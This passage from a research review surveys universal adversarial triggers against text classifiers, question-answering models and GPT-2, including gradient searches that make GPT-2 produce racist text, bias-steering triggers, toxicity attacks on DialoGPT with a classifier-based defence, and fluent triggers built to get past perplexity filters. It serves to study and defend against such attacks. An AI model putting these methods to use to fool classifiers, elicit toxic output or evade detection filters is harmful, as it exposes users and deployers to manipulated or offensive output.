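*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati et al., 2019) has nearly the same objective but chooses words differently. The search starts from random words. For each training text, it moves each trigger word's embedding a step along the gradient. The resulting point matches no word, so the search replaces the trigger word with the word whose embedding is closest to that point by angle. It does not check whether the new word improves the loss.

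Wallace and colleagues tried a similar method, measuring nearness by ordinary straight-line distance. In that case the two approaches are closely related. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient, $\mathbf{e}_a$ the current token's embedding and $\alpha$ the step size. The method picks the token whose embedding $\mathbf{e}'$ is nearest to $\mathbf{e}_a - \alpha\mathbf{g}$. Expanding the squared distance and dropping the part that is the same for every token shows that this is the token with the smallest

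$$(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}_a)\cdot\mathbf{g} \;+\; \frac{\|\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}_a\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

The first term is the first-order estimate, and the second is a penalty for distance, which grows as the step gets smaller. Take the earlier example, with the current token at (0, 0), a gradient of (−2, −1), and candidates A at (1, 0), B at (0, 3) and C at (0.5, 0.5):

| Step size | Point reached | Nearest token |
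|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | the current token |
| 1 | (2, 1) | A |
| 10 | (20, 10) | B |

A small step leaves the current token unchanged, while a very large one makes the search pick B, the token that the first-order estimate ranks first. An intermediate step rules out distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable, but the attacker has to find the right size.

Wallace and colleagues found that the first-order estimate converged faster than projection and used it in all their experiments. They took small steps in the projection version, which may be why it was slow. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is weak evidence that projection ultimately finds worse triggers.

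He and Glass provide firmer evidence against a more extreme method, which treats the input as continuous throughout and rounds it to real words only at the end. When they let the embeddings take any values, they could make the model produce 95% of 500 ordinary replies. The share fell to 63.4% when they pushed the inputs toward one-hot vectors, and to zero after they rounded to real words. Behjati and colleagues return to real words after every step, so this result does not directly apply to their method.

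On AG's News, the attack by Behjati and colleagues cut the accuracy of a recurrent classifier from 93.4% to 49.7% with one added word. Three words cut it to about 25%, the score of a model that puts every story in the same one of four classes. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about five points. Two variants of the network, one that reads in both directions and one that averages over all the words, stayed at 88% or 89% after one added word but fell to between 25% and 29% after three. Position mattered too, since a single word at the end of the story left the first network at 88.7%. These figures are for attacks that accept any wrong label. When they chose the label in advance, one word pushing toward "science and technology" cut accuracy to 55.7%, while for the other three classes accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

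### Universal changes without a trigger

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that inserted words are unlikely to preserve a text's grammar or meaning. They instead searched for one short vector to add to the embedding of every token in a text. Their program moves the vector along the gradient to raise the loss for the correct label, and shrinks it back whenever it grows longer than a fixed limit. This projection, like the one in the image attack, enforces the size limit rather than finding a word.

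On BERT, the largest vector tested cut accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Most tokens kept their nearest neighbours after the shift, with an average overlap of 83.5%.

An attacker who can only submit text cannot add such a vector, so Gao and Oates turned it into edits. For each token in a sentence, they found its nearest neighbour after the shift, then replaced the one token that had moved furthest. They report no success rate and give only a few examples, all from a task where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, replacing "and" between two short clauses with a comma changed the model's verdict from acceptable to unacceptable, though many English teachers would also reject the edited sentence.

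Some universal attacks from that year did not use gradients. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (Li, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) used an evolutionary search to find editing rules that apply to any text and make fewer than five changes, most of which look like misspellings.

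## What triggers did to classifiers and question-answering models, and why (2019)

### Sentiment

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a recurrent network that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy. Putting an insult in front of a review can make such a model call it negative, but that label would arguably be correct. They therefore barred the search from using any word on a published list of sentiment words.

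The search found a three-word trigger made up of two unrelated participles and an actor's surname. Adding it to the start of positive reviews cut the network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A trigger for the opposite direction cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The second trigger is easier to explain because it contains the word "comedy", which may appear more often in positive reviews.

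Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, but each extra word had a smaller effect. One word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. On a second network, which used ELMo's embeddings, a four-character nonsense word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

The ban on sentiment words is important for interpreting these numbers. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the attack without the ban, and the search returned three plainly negative words that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Drawing words at random and keeping the ones with the lowest loss cut accuracy to 11.3%, and repeating "bad" three times cut it to 37.8%. The attack looks stronger when sentiment words are allowed, but the result is less informative because the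 gradient adds little over random search.

It remains unclear why the two participles and the surname signal a bad film. Wallace and colleagues looked for explanations only in the other two tasks.

### Entailment

Each SNLI example pairs a premise, which is a photo caption, with a second sentence called the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They searched for words using the averaged gradients of ESIM, a recurrent model, and the Decomposable Attention model, which matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order.

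The Decomposable Attention model's answers show where the examples went:

| Correct label | Word added | Labelled entailment | Labelled neutral | Labelled contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46% | 8.58% | 1.96% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.15% | 0.42% | 99.43% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.06% | 98.40% | 1.54% |
| Neutral | none | 11.68% | 79.71% | 8.61% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.01% | 8.45% | 91.54% |
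| Contradiction | none | 5.10% | 10.10% | 84.80% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 0.03% | 29.04% | 70.93% |

Adding a single word made the models give nearly every entailment example a label the attacker chose. Accuracy fell much less on contradiction examples, where the five most damaging words lowered it by an average of 8.0 points on ESIM, 18.2 on the Decomposable Attention model and 19.4 on a third model that was not used in the search. With any of the tested words added, the models almost never predicted entailment.

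Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence could turn it into a denial, which would make "contradiction" a fair answer, but "championship" can't be read that way. Singla and colleagues likewise found that "cats", "zebras" and "mars" each cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples to below 1%.

For entailment examples, trying a set of random words worked almost as well as gradient search. In the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, the best random word cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and gradient search cut it to 0.1%. A typical random word does far less damage. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* tested ELECTRA, a text encoder similar to BERT, and its accuracy on entailment examples fell from 90.2% to 71.2% with arbitrary words and to 25.8% with words that a gradient search had found on ESIM.

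### Giveaway words in SNLI

A likely source of these words was known a year before the triggers. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the workers used shortcuts. For a false sentence, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the people were asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, so they wrote about cats. For a true sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or a beach with "outdoors", and for a neutral one, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad".

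The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors.

Accidental links of this kind are called dataset artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues measured how well they predict the label by training a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

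They ranked individual words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly over them scores 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions scores log 3, about 1.10. Rare words would often rank near the top by chance, so they first added 100 to every count. A word seen 300 times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 400, 100 and 100, and scores log 2, about 0.69. A word seen six times, all in contradictions, scores only about 0.04.

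Wallace and colleagues used the same ranking to check their triggers. All ten words that they list as pushing toward contradiction were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked first in the vocabulary. Eight of the ten neutral words were above the 98th percentile. The match was weakest for entailment, the label that triggers could hardly ever produce. Only five of its ten words were above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

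Wallace and colleagues also took words from the top of the contradiction ranking, without any search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker with the training data could therefore find triggers by counting words, without using gradients. Singla and colleagues searched without premises, using only hypotheses they had generated from the model itself, and the resulting triggers worked about as well as those from full premise-hypothesis pairs.

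PMI probably misses some giveaway words. *Competency Problems* (2021) points out that PMI measures how strongly a word is skewed toward a label but ignores how much evidence there is for the skew, so very common words with a mild skew rank low. A statistical test that accounts for both found far more artifact words in SNLI.

Later models and datasets still have this problem. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, then scored below chance on the hypotheses that earlier hypothesis-only models had got wrong, so it was following misleading cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artifacts in data written by language models as well. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "nobody" is still among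 the strongest signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis.

### Why nothing flips to entailment

Entailment also has giveaway words ("outdoors", "animal"), but they fail as triggers toward that label. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because models judge entailment mostly by word overlap, meaning how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

There is good evidence that models learn to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. Crowd workers often wrote a true sentence by deleting words from the caption, and Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses lie wholly inside their premise, against 0.2% of the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models on pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". Both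 ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model labelled nearly all of these pairs as entailment. They had been trained on MultiNLI, a sister dataset of SNLI, so the result applies to SNLI-trained models only if they learn the same habit.

A trigger adds the same word to every hypothesis, so it raises the overlap only when the premise happens to contain that word, and otherwise lowers it. If all six words of a hypothesis occur in its premise, adding "cats" when the premise lacks it reduces the overlap from 100% to 86%. If only two of the six occur there, the overlap falls from 33% to 29%. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found that low overlap strongly biases models against entailment. This would also help explain why entailment examples break so easily. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "spaghetti" in front of hypotheses, accuracy on entailment examples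 dropped from 91.0% to 19.6%, while accuracy on contradiction examples rose from 79.5% to 89.7%.

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* argues instead that contradiction examples contain more words strongly associated with their label, so adding one word at the front can't change the prediction. By its count, the five words most associated with each label occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. The paper doesn't compare contradiction examples with and without such words, which would have been the obvious test.

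The explanations are compatible, and each covers something the other leaves out. Overlap explains why the entailment label vanishes from every attacked row of the table, but it does little to explain why most contradiction examples don't move to neutral either. Giveaway words already in the sentence could explain that.

### A planted answer in SQuAD

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed, two years before the triggers, that added text can mislead reading-comprehension models. For each question, Jia and Liang wrote a sentence that resembled the question but concerned something else, and added it to the end of the paragraph. BiDAF, a widely used model that matches question words with paragraph words, fell from 75.5 to 34.3 on a score that gives partial credit for overlapping answers. People given one such sentence per question lost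 only 3.4 points.

Jia and Liang described reading models as having the opposite weakness to image classifiers, whose predictions shift with changes that don't matter. Reading models don't respond to changes that do matter, and they answer from a sentence about the wrong person because it shares words with the question.

Their attack needs a new sentence for each question. Wallace and colleagues wanted a single trigger that would work on every question of a given type. Each trigger contained a false answer: a violent phrase for "why" questions, Donald Trump for "who", January 2014 for "when" and New York for "where". An attack counted as a success only if BiDAF's answer matched the planted phrase exactly.

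| Question | Number of questions | Planted answer alone | Answer with associated words | Searched trigger | Searched trigger, question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% | 100% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 100% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% | 100% |

The searched triggers succeeded on between a third and a half of the questions, far more often than the planted answer did on its own. Without an attack, BiDAF marks the exact right answer to only 32.3% of "why" questions, and under attack it gave the planted answer about as often. The violent phrase never occurs in SQuAD, so BiDAF can't have memorised it as an answer.

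The 72% success rate on "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a different model than the one originally attacked. Wallace and colleagues removed words and punctuation from the "why" trigger and tested the shorter versions on a BiDAF model that uses ELMo embeddings. The best version, which they picked by querying that model, succeeded on 113 of the 155 questions (72.9%). On the original BiDAF, the full trigger succeeded on 31.6%, and removing any token made it weaker.

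### What the SQuAD triggers exploit

If SQuAD worked like SNLI, the trigger words would be ones that usually appear near answers of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues tested this by taking the four tokens before and after each correct answer and computing their PMI with the question word. "Because" has the highest PMI with "why". But "why" and "how", which are in the same trigger, never occur in those positions, and "known" is at the 1st percentile.

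They then took the ten words most associated with each question type, made twenty random combinations of them, and kept the best as the trigger. The table's fourth column gives the results. The associated words do much better than the planted answer alone only on "who" questions, and even there they reach about half the rate of the searched trigger. Choosing words by association was nearly enough to break an SNLI model, but it barely works on SQuAD.

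Another candidate is a shortcut that *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) describes: choosing a span of the expected type (a date for "when", a person for "who") near important words from the question. The paper's fairly simple model, built around this rule, matched the best results of the time, so the shortcut clearly works well on SQuAD.

To test for type matching, Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?". The triggers then worked on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions. Given only "who?", BiDAF chose the planted name over every real name in the paragraph in all 1,109 cases.

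This is strong evidence that the model uses something like the shortcut, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's type. Several triggers repeat the question word right beside the planted answer, so when the question is only "who?", the trigger matches the entire question. The model might be responding to the repeated word, the answer's type, or both.

Wallace and colleagues also cite *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) as showing that a model's answer often stays the same when only the question word is left. But on SQuAD, that study found that BiDAF gave the exact right answer to 67.9% of full questions and only 7.0% of questions cut to their first token, so at least six in ten answers must have changed. On ordinary paragraphs, BiDAF evidently needs the rest of the question.

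The remaining words in the question also protect the model from a trigger by drawing it toward the sentence in the paragraph that shares them. A one-word question lacks this protection. Jia and Liang saw a similar effect with their added sentences. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where a BiDAF ensemble resisted the attack, compared with 21.0% of the cases where the ensemble was fooled.

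Wallace and colleagues also tested the triggers after replacing the planted answer with another of the same type, such as Los Angeles for New York, and leaving the surrounding words unchanged. The attack's success rate rose from 31.6% to 44.5% on "why" questions, fell from 48.3% to 40.8% on "who" questions, and rose slightly on the other two question types. Much of the triggers' effect therefore comes from the surrounding words, which an attacker can reuse with a new answer. The test doesn't show whether an answer of a different type would work, such as a date in a "who" trigger.

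For the last tests they used triggers from a search on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting weights. They shuffled the words around the planted answer ten times, and separately moved the whole trigger from the start of the paragraph to the end:

| Question | Original | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best of ten | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
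| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

The paper concludes that order matters but that several orders work, since the best shuffle comes close to the original. That holds for three of the four triggers. The "why" trigger's success rate drops sharply under every shuffle, probably because it depends on having "because" and a colon directly before the answer, as in an ordinary explanation. It is also the only trigger that works better at the end of the passage than at the start. The "who" and "when" triggers lose more than half their success at the end, so they depend partly on being at the start, where the search had put them.

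### Faults in the data and faults in the model

In SNLI, the cue that a trigger exploits can be found by counting words in the training data, but the models still give it too much weight. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that a classifier shown only the hypothesis got right and those it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention model scored 92.4% on the first group and 69.4% on the second, and ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. Chance is about a third, so the scores on the second group show that both models had learned a good deal beyond giveaway words, yet adding the single word "nobody" as a trigger overrode it.

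A short round of extra training can also help show whether a weakness comes from the model or its training data. If a few altered examples fix the weakness without hurting ordinary accuracy, the model was able to learn the task, but the original data wasn't enough for it to do so. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers. ELECTRA's accuracy on entailment examples with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1%, while its accuracy on clean ones fell from 90.2% to 88.9%. This suggests that the weakness came from the data, but the test used the same kind of trigger as the training, so the model may only have learned to ignore an odd first word.

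For SQuAD, it is harder to tell whether the model or the dataset is at fault. No list of words accounts for the triggers, so the fault seems to lie in a general rule the model follows. But that rule also helps the model score well on the dataset. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

Earlier tests could find such habits only if a researcher already suspected them. For example, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis to test a suspicion that the word "not" would mislead models. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, so it is a cleaner test than "nobody" at the front, but it tests only that one suspicion. A trigger search can find words that nobody suspected, and on SNLI it returned "championship"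 and "cats" along with the expected negations.

Other researchers soon used the search this way. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) ran it on a model that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, and 8 of its 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere". The caveat about "nobody" is more serious here, since a negation may reverse a claim. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. Eight words strongly associated with fair clauses cut its accuracy on unfair ones from about 80% to about 60%, while an eight-token trigger found by the search cut it to 16.9%. Counting words explains part of that model's weakness, more than it did for SQuAD and much less than for SNLI.

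## Triggers that make GPT-2 produce toxic and biased text (2019 to 2022)

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates open-ended text rather than predicting a label. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger that increased the probability GPT-2 assigned to their thirty racist statements.

### The GPT-2 trigger

The search ran on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, and returned six tokens that make no sense as a phrase. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts from the trigger alone, sampling each token from the ten most probable, and labelled the texts by hand. They judged 63% explicitly racist and 98% racial, offensive or both. The trigger ends with the name of a racial group, so as a control they prompted the model with only that name, and 2 of 100 texts were explicitly racist. When they put another group's name in the trigger, the outputs were still extremely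 offensive, but they give no count.

Each text got one of four labels, yet the shares in the appendix add up to 110%: 63% racist, 20% racial but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% neither. If the 98% and the 2% are right, the other three shares add up to ten points too many. The main text repeats the 63%, so the error is more likely in one of the others. Even a true figure of 53% would be far above the control. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap either. With 100 texts, a result of 63% is consistent with a true rate between about 53% and 72%, and a result of 2% with a true rate of up to about 7%.

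The labels are a weaker part of the evidence. Wallace and colleagues labelled the texts themselves and call such judgments "highly subjective". One published text labelled "racist" is an invented news story about a politician's remarks on Black voters, which another reader might have labelled "racial".

GPT-2 also generated all 100 texts from the trigger alone. Wallace and colleagues claim that the trigger works in front of any user's text. They give examples and invite readers to try an online demo, but they report no success rate for this claim.

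### GPT-2 without a trigger

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often five language models, including GPT-2, produce toxic text without an adversarial trigger. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had the models continue the first half 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. They scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a comment is to strike readers as rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

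They report how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, which is not comparable with a share of single texts. But if every continuation is toxic with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one in 25 is

$$1-(1-p)^{25},$$

and one can solve for $p$. For GPT-2 this gives:

| What GPT-2 started from | At least one toxic text in 25 | Implied rate per text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | about 1.6% |
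| Non-toxic half-sentence | 48% | at least 2.6% |
| Toxic half-sentence | 88% | at least 8.1% |

The last two rates are minimums because some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to toxic text. If half the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did, the middle column and the true rate per text would both be 50%.

The 1.6% is close to the 2% that Wallace and colleagues found with their control, although the first is a machine-measured rate of toxic text of any kind and the second is a hand-counted rate of explicit racism. The trigger therefore made toxic text, which is rare after an ordinary start, the most common result.

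Ordinary prompts can also make GPT-2 produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one text scoring 0.9 or higher for toxicity from every model they tested, including versions of GPT-2 they had modified to be less toxic. Some of these prompts were harmless and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". An attacker could also type a racist sentence and let GPT-2 continue it. Wallace and colleagues didn't test that, so their result doesn't show how much better a trigger found by search is than a crude prompt.

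GPT-2's tendency to produce toxic text came from its training data. OpenAI collected about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. By Perspective's scores, 4.3% of the pages were still toxic, and at least 63,000 had also circulated in communities that Reddit has banned or restricted. Further training on 150,000 non-toxic pages reduced the 48% in the table to 23%. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs reduced it only to 43%, so GPT-2 could easily be toxic without those words.

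### Topic and stance

If a trigger works by bringing out material the model has learned, the same search should work for other subjects. Heidenreich and Williams tried four in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star* (2021): vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the debunked PizzaGate conspiracy theory, and the shape of the Earth. For each, they wrote three sets of example texts, one supporting a claim, one opposing it and one mixing the two. They found 50 triggers per set, generated 20 texts from each trigger, and marked by hand which texts were on the topic. They published only the flat-Earth triggers because they thought the others were too risky.

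| Claim | Average of 50 triggers: supporting, mixed, opposing examples | Best trigger: supporting, mixed, opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 88%, 83%, 85% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Climate change is human-caused | 85%, 86%, 73% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| PizzaGate is real | 17%, 50%, 39% | 50%, 95%, 90% |
| The Earth is flat | 17%, 19%, 6% | 75%, 70%, 55% |

The right-hand column overstates the method's success. Heidenreich and Williams picked the best of 50 triggers and scored it on the same 20 texts they used to pick it, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. They also used no control prompt. The published flat-Earth triggers mention the Earth, so some of the success may come from naming the subject.

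Controlling the text's stance was much harder. Climate triggers mostly produced text that accepted human-caused climate change, and vaccine triggers leaned toward anti-vaccination text, even with examples of the opposite stance. Changing the examples weakened these leanings but didn't reverse them on average. On PizzaGate and the flat Earth, the examples shifted the stance, but few of the texts were on topic.

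*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It measured how close triggers lie to groups of sentences in the model's numerical representation of text. The flat-Earth trigger and a new anti-vaccination trigger lay close to their target texts, but also to sentences that argued the other side. Some of the generated text defended vaccines or argued that the Earth is round. A six-token trigger seems to convey a subject much better than it conveys an opinion about that subject.

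### Bias toward groups, in both directions

Besides producing offensive texts like those above, a model can treat groups unequally in sentences that each look harmless. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) used the search both to increase and to reduce this unequal treatment.

They measured "regard", meaning how a text affects the way society sees a person. This differs from sentiment, since a sentence about a kind man who died alone is sad but shows positive regard for him. Their examples were 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive descriptions of people. Let $F(r, g)$ be the total log-probability of the examples with regard $r$ when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group $g$, such as "The woman was described as". To get negative text about group A and positive text about group B, the search maximizes

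$$F(\text{neg}, A) + F(\text{pos}, B) - F(\text{pos}, A) - F(\text{neg}, B).$$

To reduce bias, it maximizes

$$F(\text{neu}, A) + F(\text{pos}, A) + F(\text{neu}, B) + F(\text{pos}, B) - F(\text{neg}, A) - F(\text{neg}, B).$$

The second formula pushes the text about both groups away from the negative examples. It doesn't compare the groups, so any equality between them is a by-product.

Sheng and colleagues compared men with women, Black with white people, and gay with straight people. For each group, they generated 1,000 texts from the small GPT-2 under each of four conditions: no trigger, a trigger meant to widen the existing gap, one meant to reverse it, and one meant to reduce bias. A classifier that was right on about 80% of test sentences labelled the regard each text showed for the group. Triggers could widen or reverse the gap for all three pairs, though to very different degrees.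 The bias-reducing triggers always shrank the difference in negative text between the paired groups.

Crowd workers checked 2,400 of the texts, with three workers per text. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sheng and colleagues averaged the regard for each group and condition and found a correlation of 0.69 between the workers' averages and the classifier's. That is high enough to trust the direction of the large effects, but not to rank the small ones.

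The triggers again worked largely by changing the topic. The one that reduced racial bias contains words about photography and nature, and the texts about both groups were full of such words. A person known for loving nature comes across well, but the trigger replaced the topic on which the model was biased and may not have changed the bias.

Sheng and colleagues then prompted DialoGPT, a dialogue model built on GPT-2, to say what people with typically Black or typically white names were known for. Without a trigger, the average regard was 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for white names. With a bias-reducing trigger, it was 0.53 and 0.52, and the effect held for names that the search hadn't used. Average regard for each group rose by roughly two to three times the original gap between them.

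The original racial gap of 0.07 is less certain than its reported z-score of 22.7 suggests. Sheng and colleagues split the names at random 100 times and found that the gap between random halves had a standard deviation of 0.03, so the racial gap is only about 2.3 standard deviations. They seem to have divided by the uncertainty of the average over 100 splits, which is ten times smaller. The racial gap is still probably real, but the gap between female and male names, 0.31 against 0.35, is about 1.3 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

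*ROBBIE* (2023) later used the same search to reduce bias. Its examples were the target model's own outputs, which a classifier had sorted into good and bad.

### Toxic replies in a conversation

A nonsense phrase is easy to notice in a chat, and a speech-driven assistant would never receive one. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) looked for attack messages that fit the conversation. They had two copies of DialoGPT hold 100 ten-turn conversations, half on neutral topics and half on more sensitive ones from Reddit, and one copy attacked the other on the third turn.

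They compared three kinds of attack. The first was the usual six-token trigger. The second added a term to the objective that rewards probable text. In the third, the search supplied only one token, DialoGPT generated several messages from that token and the conversation so far, and the attack used the message that toxicity classifiers scored as most toxic. The average perplexity of the attack messages under GPT-2 was about ten million for the first kind, ten thousand for the second and 160 for the third, compared with 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation. Crowd workers found the third kind the most fluent and the most relevant.

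The workers judged that all three kinds drew a toxic reply in about 20% of conversations. Mehrabi and colleagues also attacked the model themselves by chatting with it and succeeded in 10% of cases, so the search at most doubled the rate, and the samples are small enough that the true difference could be less. The messages were inconspicuous only in the sense that they were fluent. The attack was weakest when Mehrabi and colleagues sent the least toxic candidate instead of the most toxic one. Toxic messages drew toxic replies, as Gehman and colleagues had found with toxic prompts.

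Their defence uses a classifier to check each reply before the user sees it. If the reply is toxic, one analysis tool finds the word that caused the classifier to flag it, and a second finds the word in the user's message that led the model to produce that word. The program masks the user's word and generates a new reply, repeating the process if necessary. Masking one word was nearly always enough. The alternative, a stock sentence that changes the subject, is safe, but the workers rated it poorly for relevance.

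The defence removed every toxic reply according to the classifier that guides it, as expected, since the program repeats until that classifier no longer labels the reply toxic. A more informative test used GPT-2 with the 100,000 prompts from Gehman and colleagues. One round of the defence cut the number of toxic texts by 81% according to the same classifier, but by 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to a third classifier, so much of the apparent success depended on which classifier was used. The method also requires a single word to be responsible for the toxic reply, and Mehrabi and colleagues expect it to fail on subtler cases.

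### An unsteady yardstick

Many of these numbers come from Perspective, which has known faults. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts by hand, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective's scores, compared with 0.83 for 100 human-written web pages. They also found that Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to text that resembles African American English. A method that lowers the scores might therefore do so partly by suppressing that dialect.

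Perspective's scores also change over time, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues showed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored the prompts from 2020, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Google had retrained Perspective in the meantime, often without an announcement. For one method of making GPT-2 less toxic, published only a few months earlier, rescoring the same outputs lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A rate such as the 48% in the table above applies to Perspective as it was in 2020, and comparing it with a later paper's rate means little unless someone rescores both sets of texts.

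Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models.

### After alignment training

GPT-2 and DialoGPT are now of historical interest, partly because nobody had trained them to refuse anything. Developers have since added alignment training, which rewards a model for responses people prefer, and current chat models rarely produce toxic or biased text in ordinary use.

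*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how training against toxic output changes GPT-2 internally, which is practical to study because the model is small. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The model then produced less toxic text, but its weights barely changed. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The weight vectors that promote toxic words were still there and could still bring out toxic text, but many tiny changes together kept the model from using them. This evidence comes from one small model and one training method, but it is consistent with the greedy coordinate gradient searches of 2023, which found sequences that made aligned chat models give answers they normally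 refuse.

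## Triggers that read like ordinary text (2020 to 2026)

Nonsense triggers are easy to catch. A reader sees unrelated words in front of a review, and a program only has to look up how common the words are. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) checked the three-word trigger that Wallace and colleagues had used to make a classifier label positive reviews negative. Its words had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. Researchers later proposed perplexity filters for chat models on the same principle. To get past such checks, an attacker needs a trigger that reads like ordinary English.

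### Searching the input of a text generator

Instead of swapping tokens one at a time, Song and colleagues searched through the inputs of a program that already writes phrases. Their generator, an adversarially regularized autoencoder, has two parts. The first learns to compress a sentence into a list of numbers and to rebuild the sentence from that list. The second learns to turn random noise into lists that look like compressed real sentences. After training on a large collection of English sentences, the generator turns a noise vector $n$ into a trigger $t$ in two steps:

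$$z = \text{Generator}(n), \qquad t = \text{Decoder}(z).$$

The program puts $t$ in front of a batch of texts, runs the classifier, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $n$. Unlike a token, the noise vector can move by any small amount. The one remaining jump is the decoder's choice of each word. Song and colleagues got around it with a relative of the Gumbel softmax, a method that picks a definite word on the forward pass but lets slopes through on the backward pass. Each step is then

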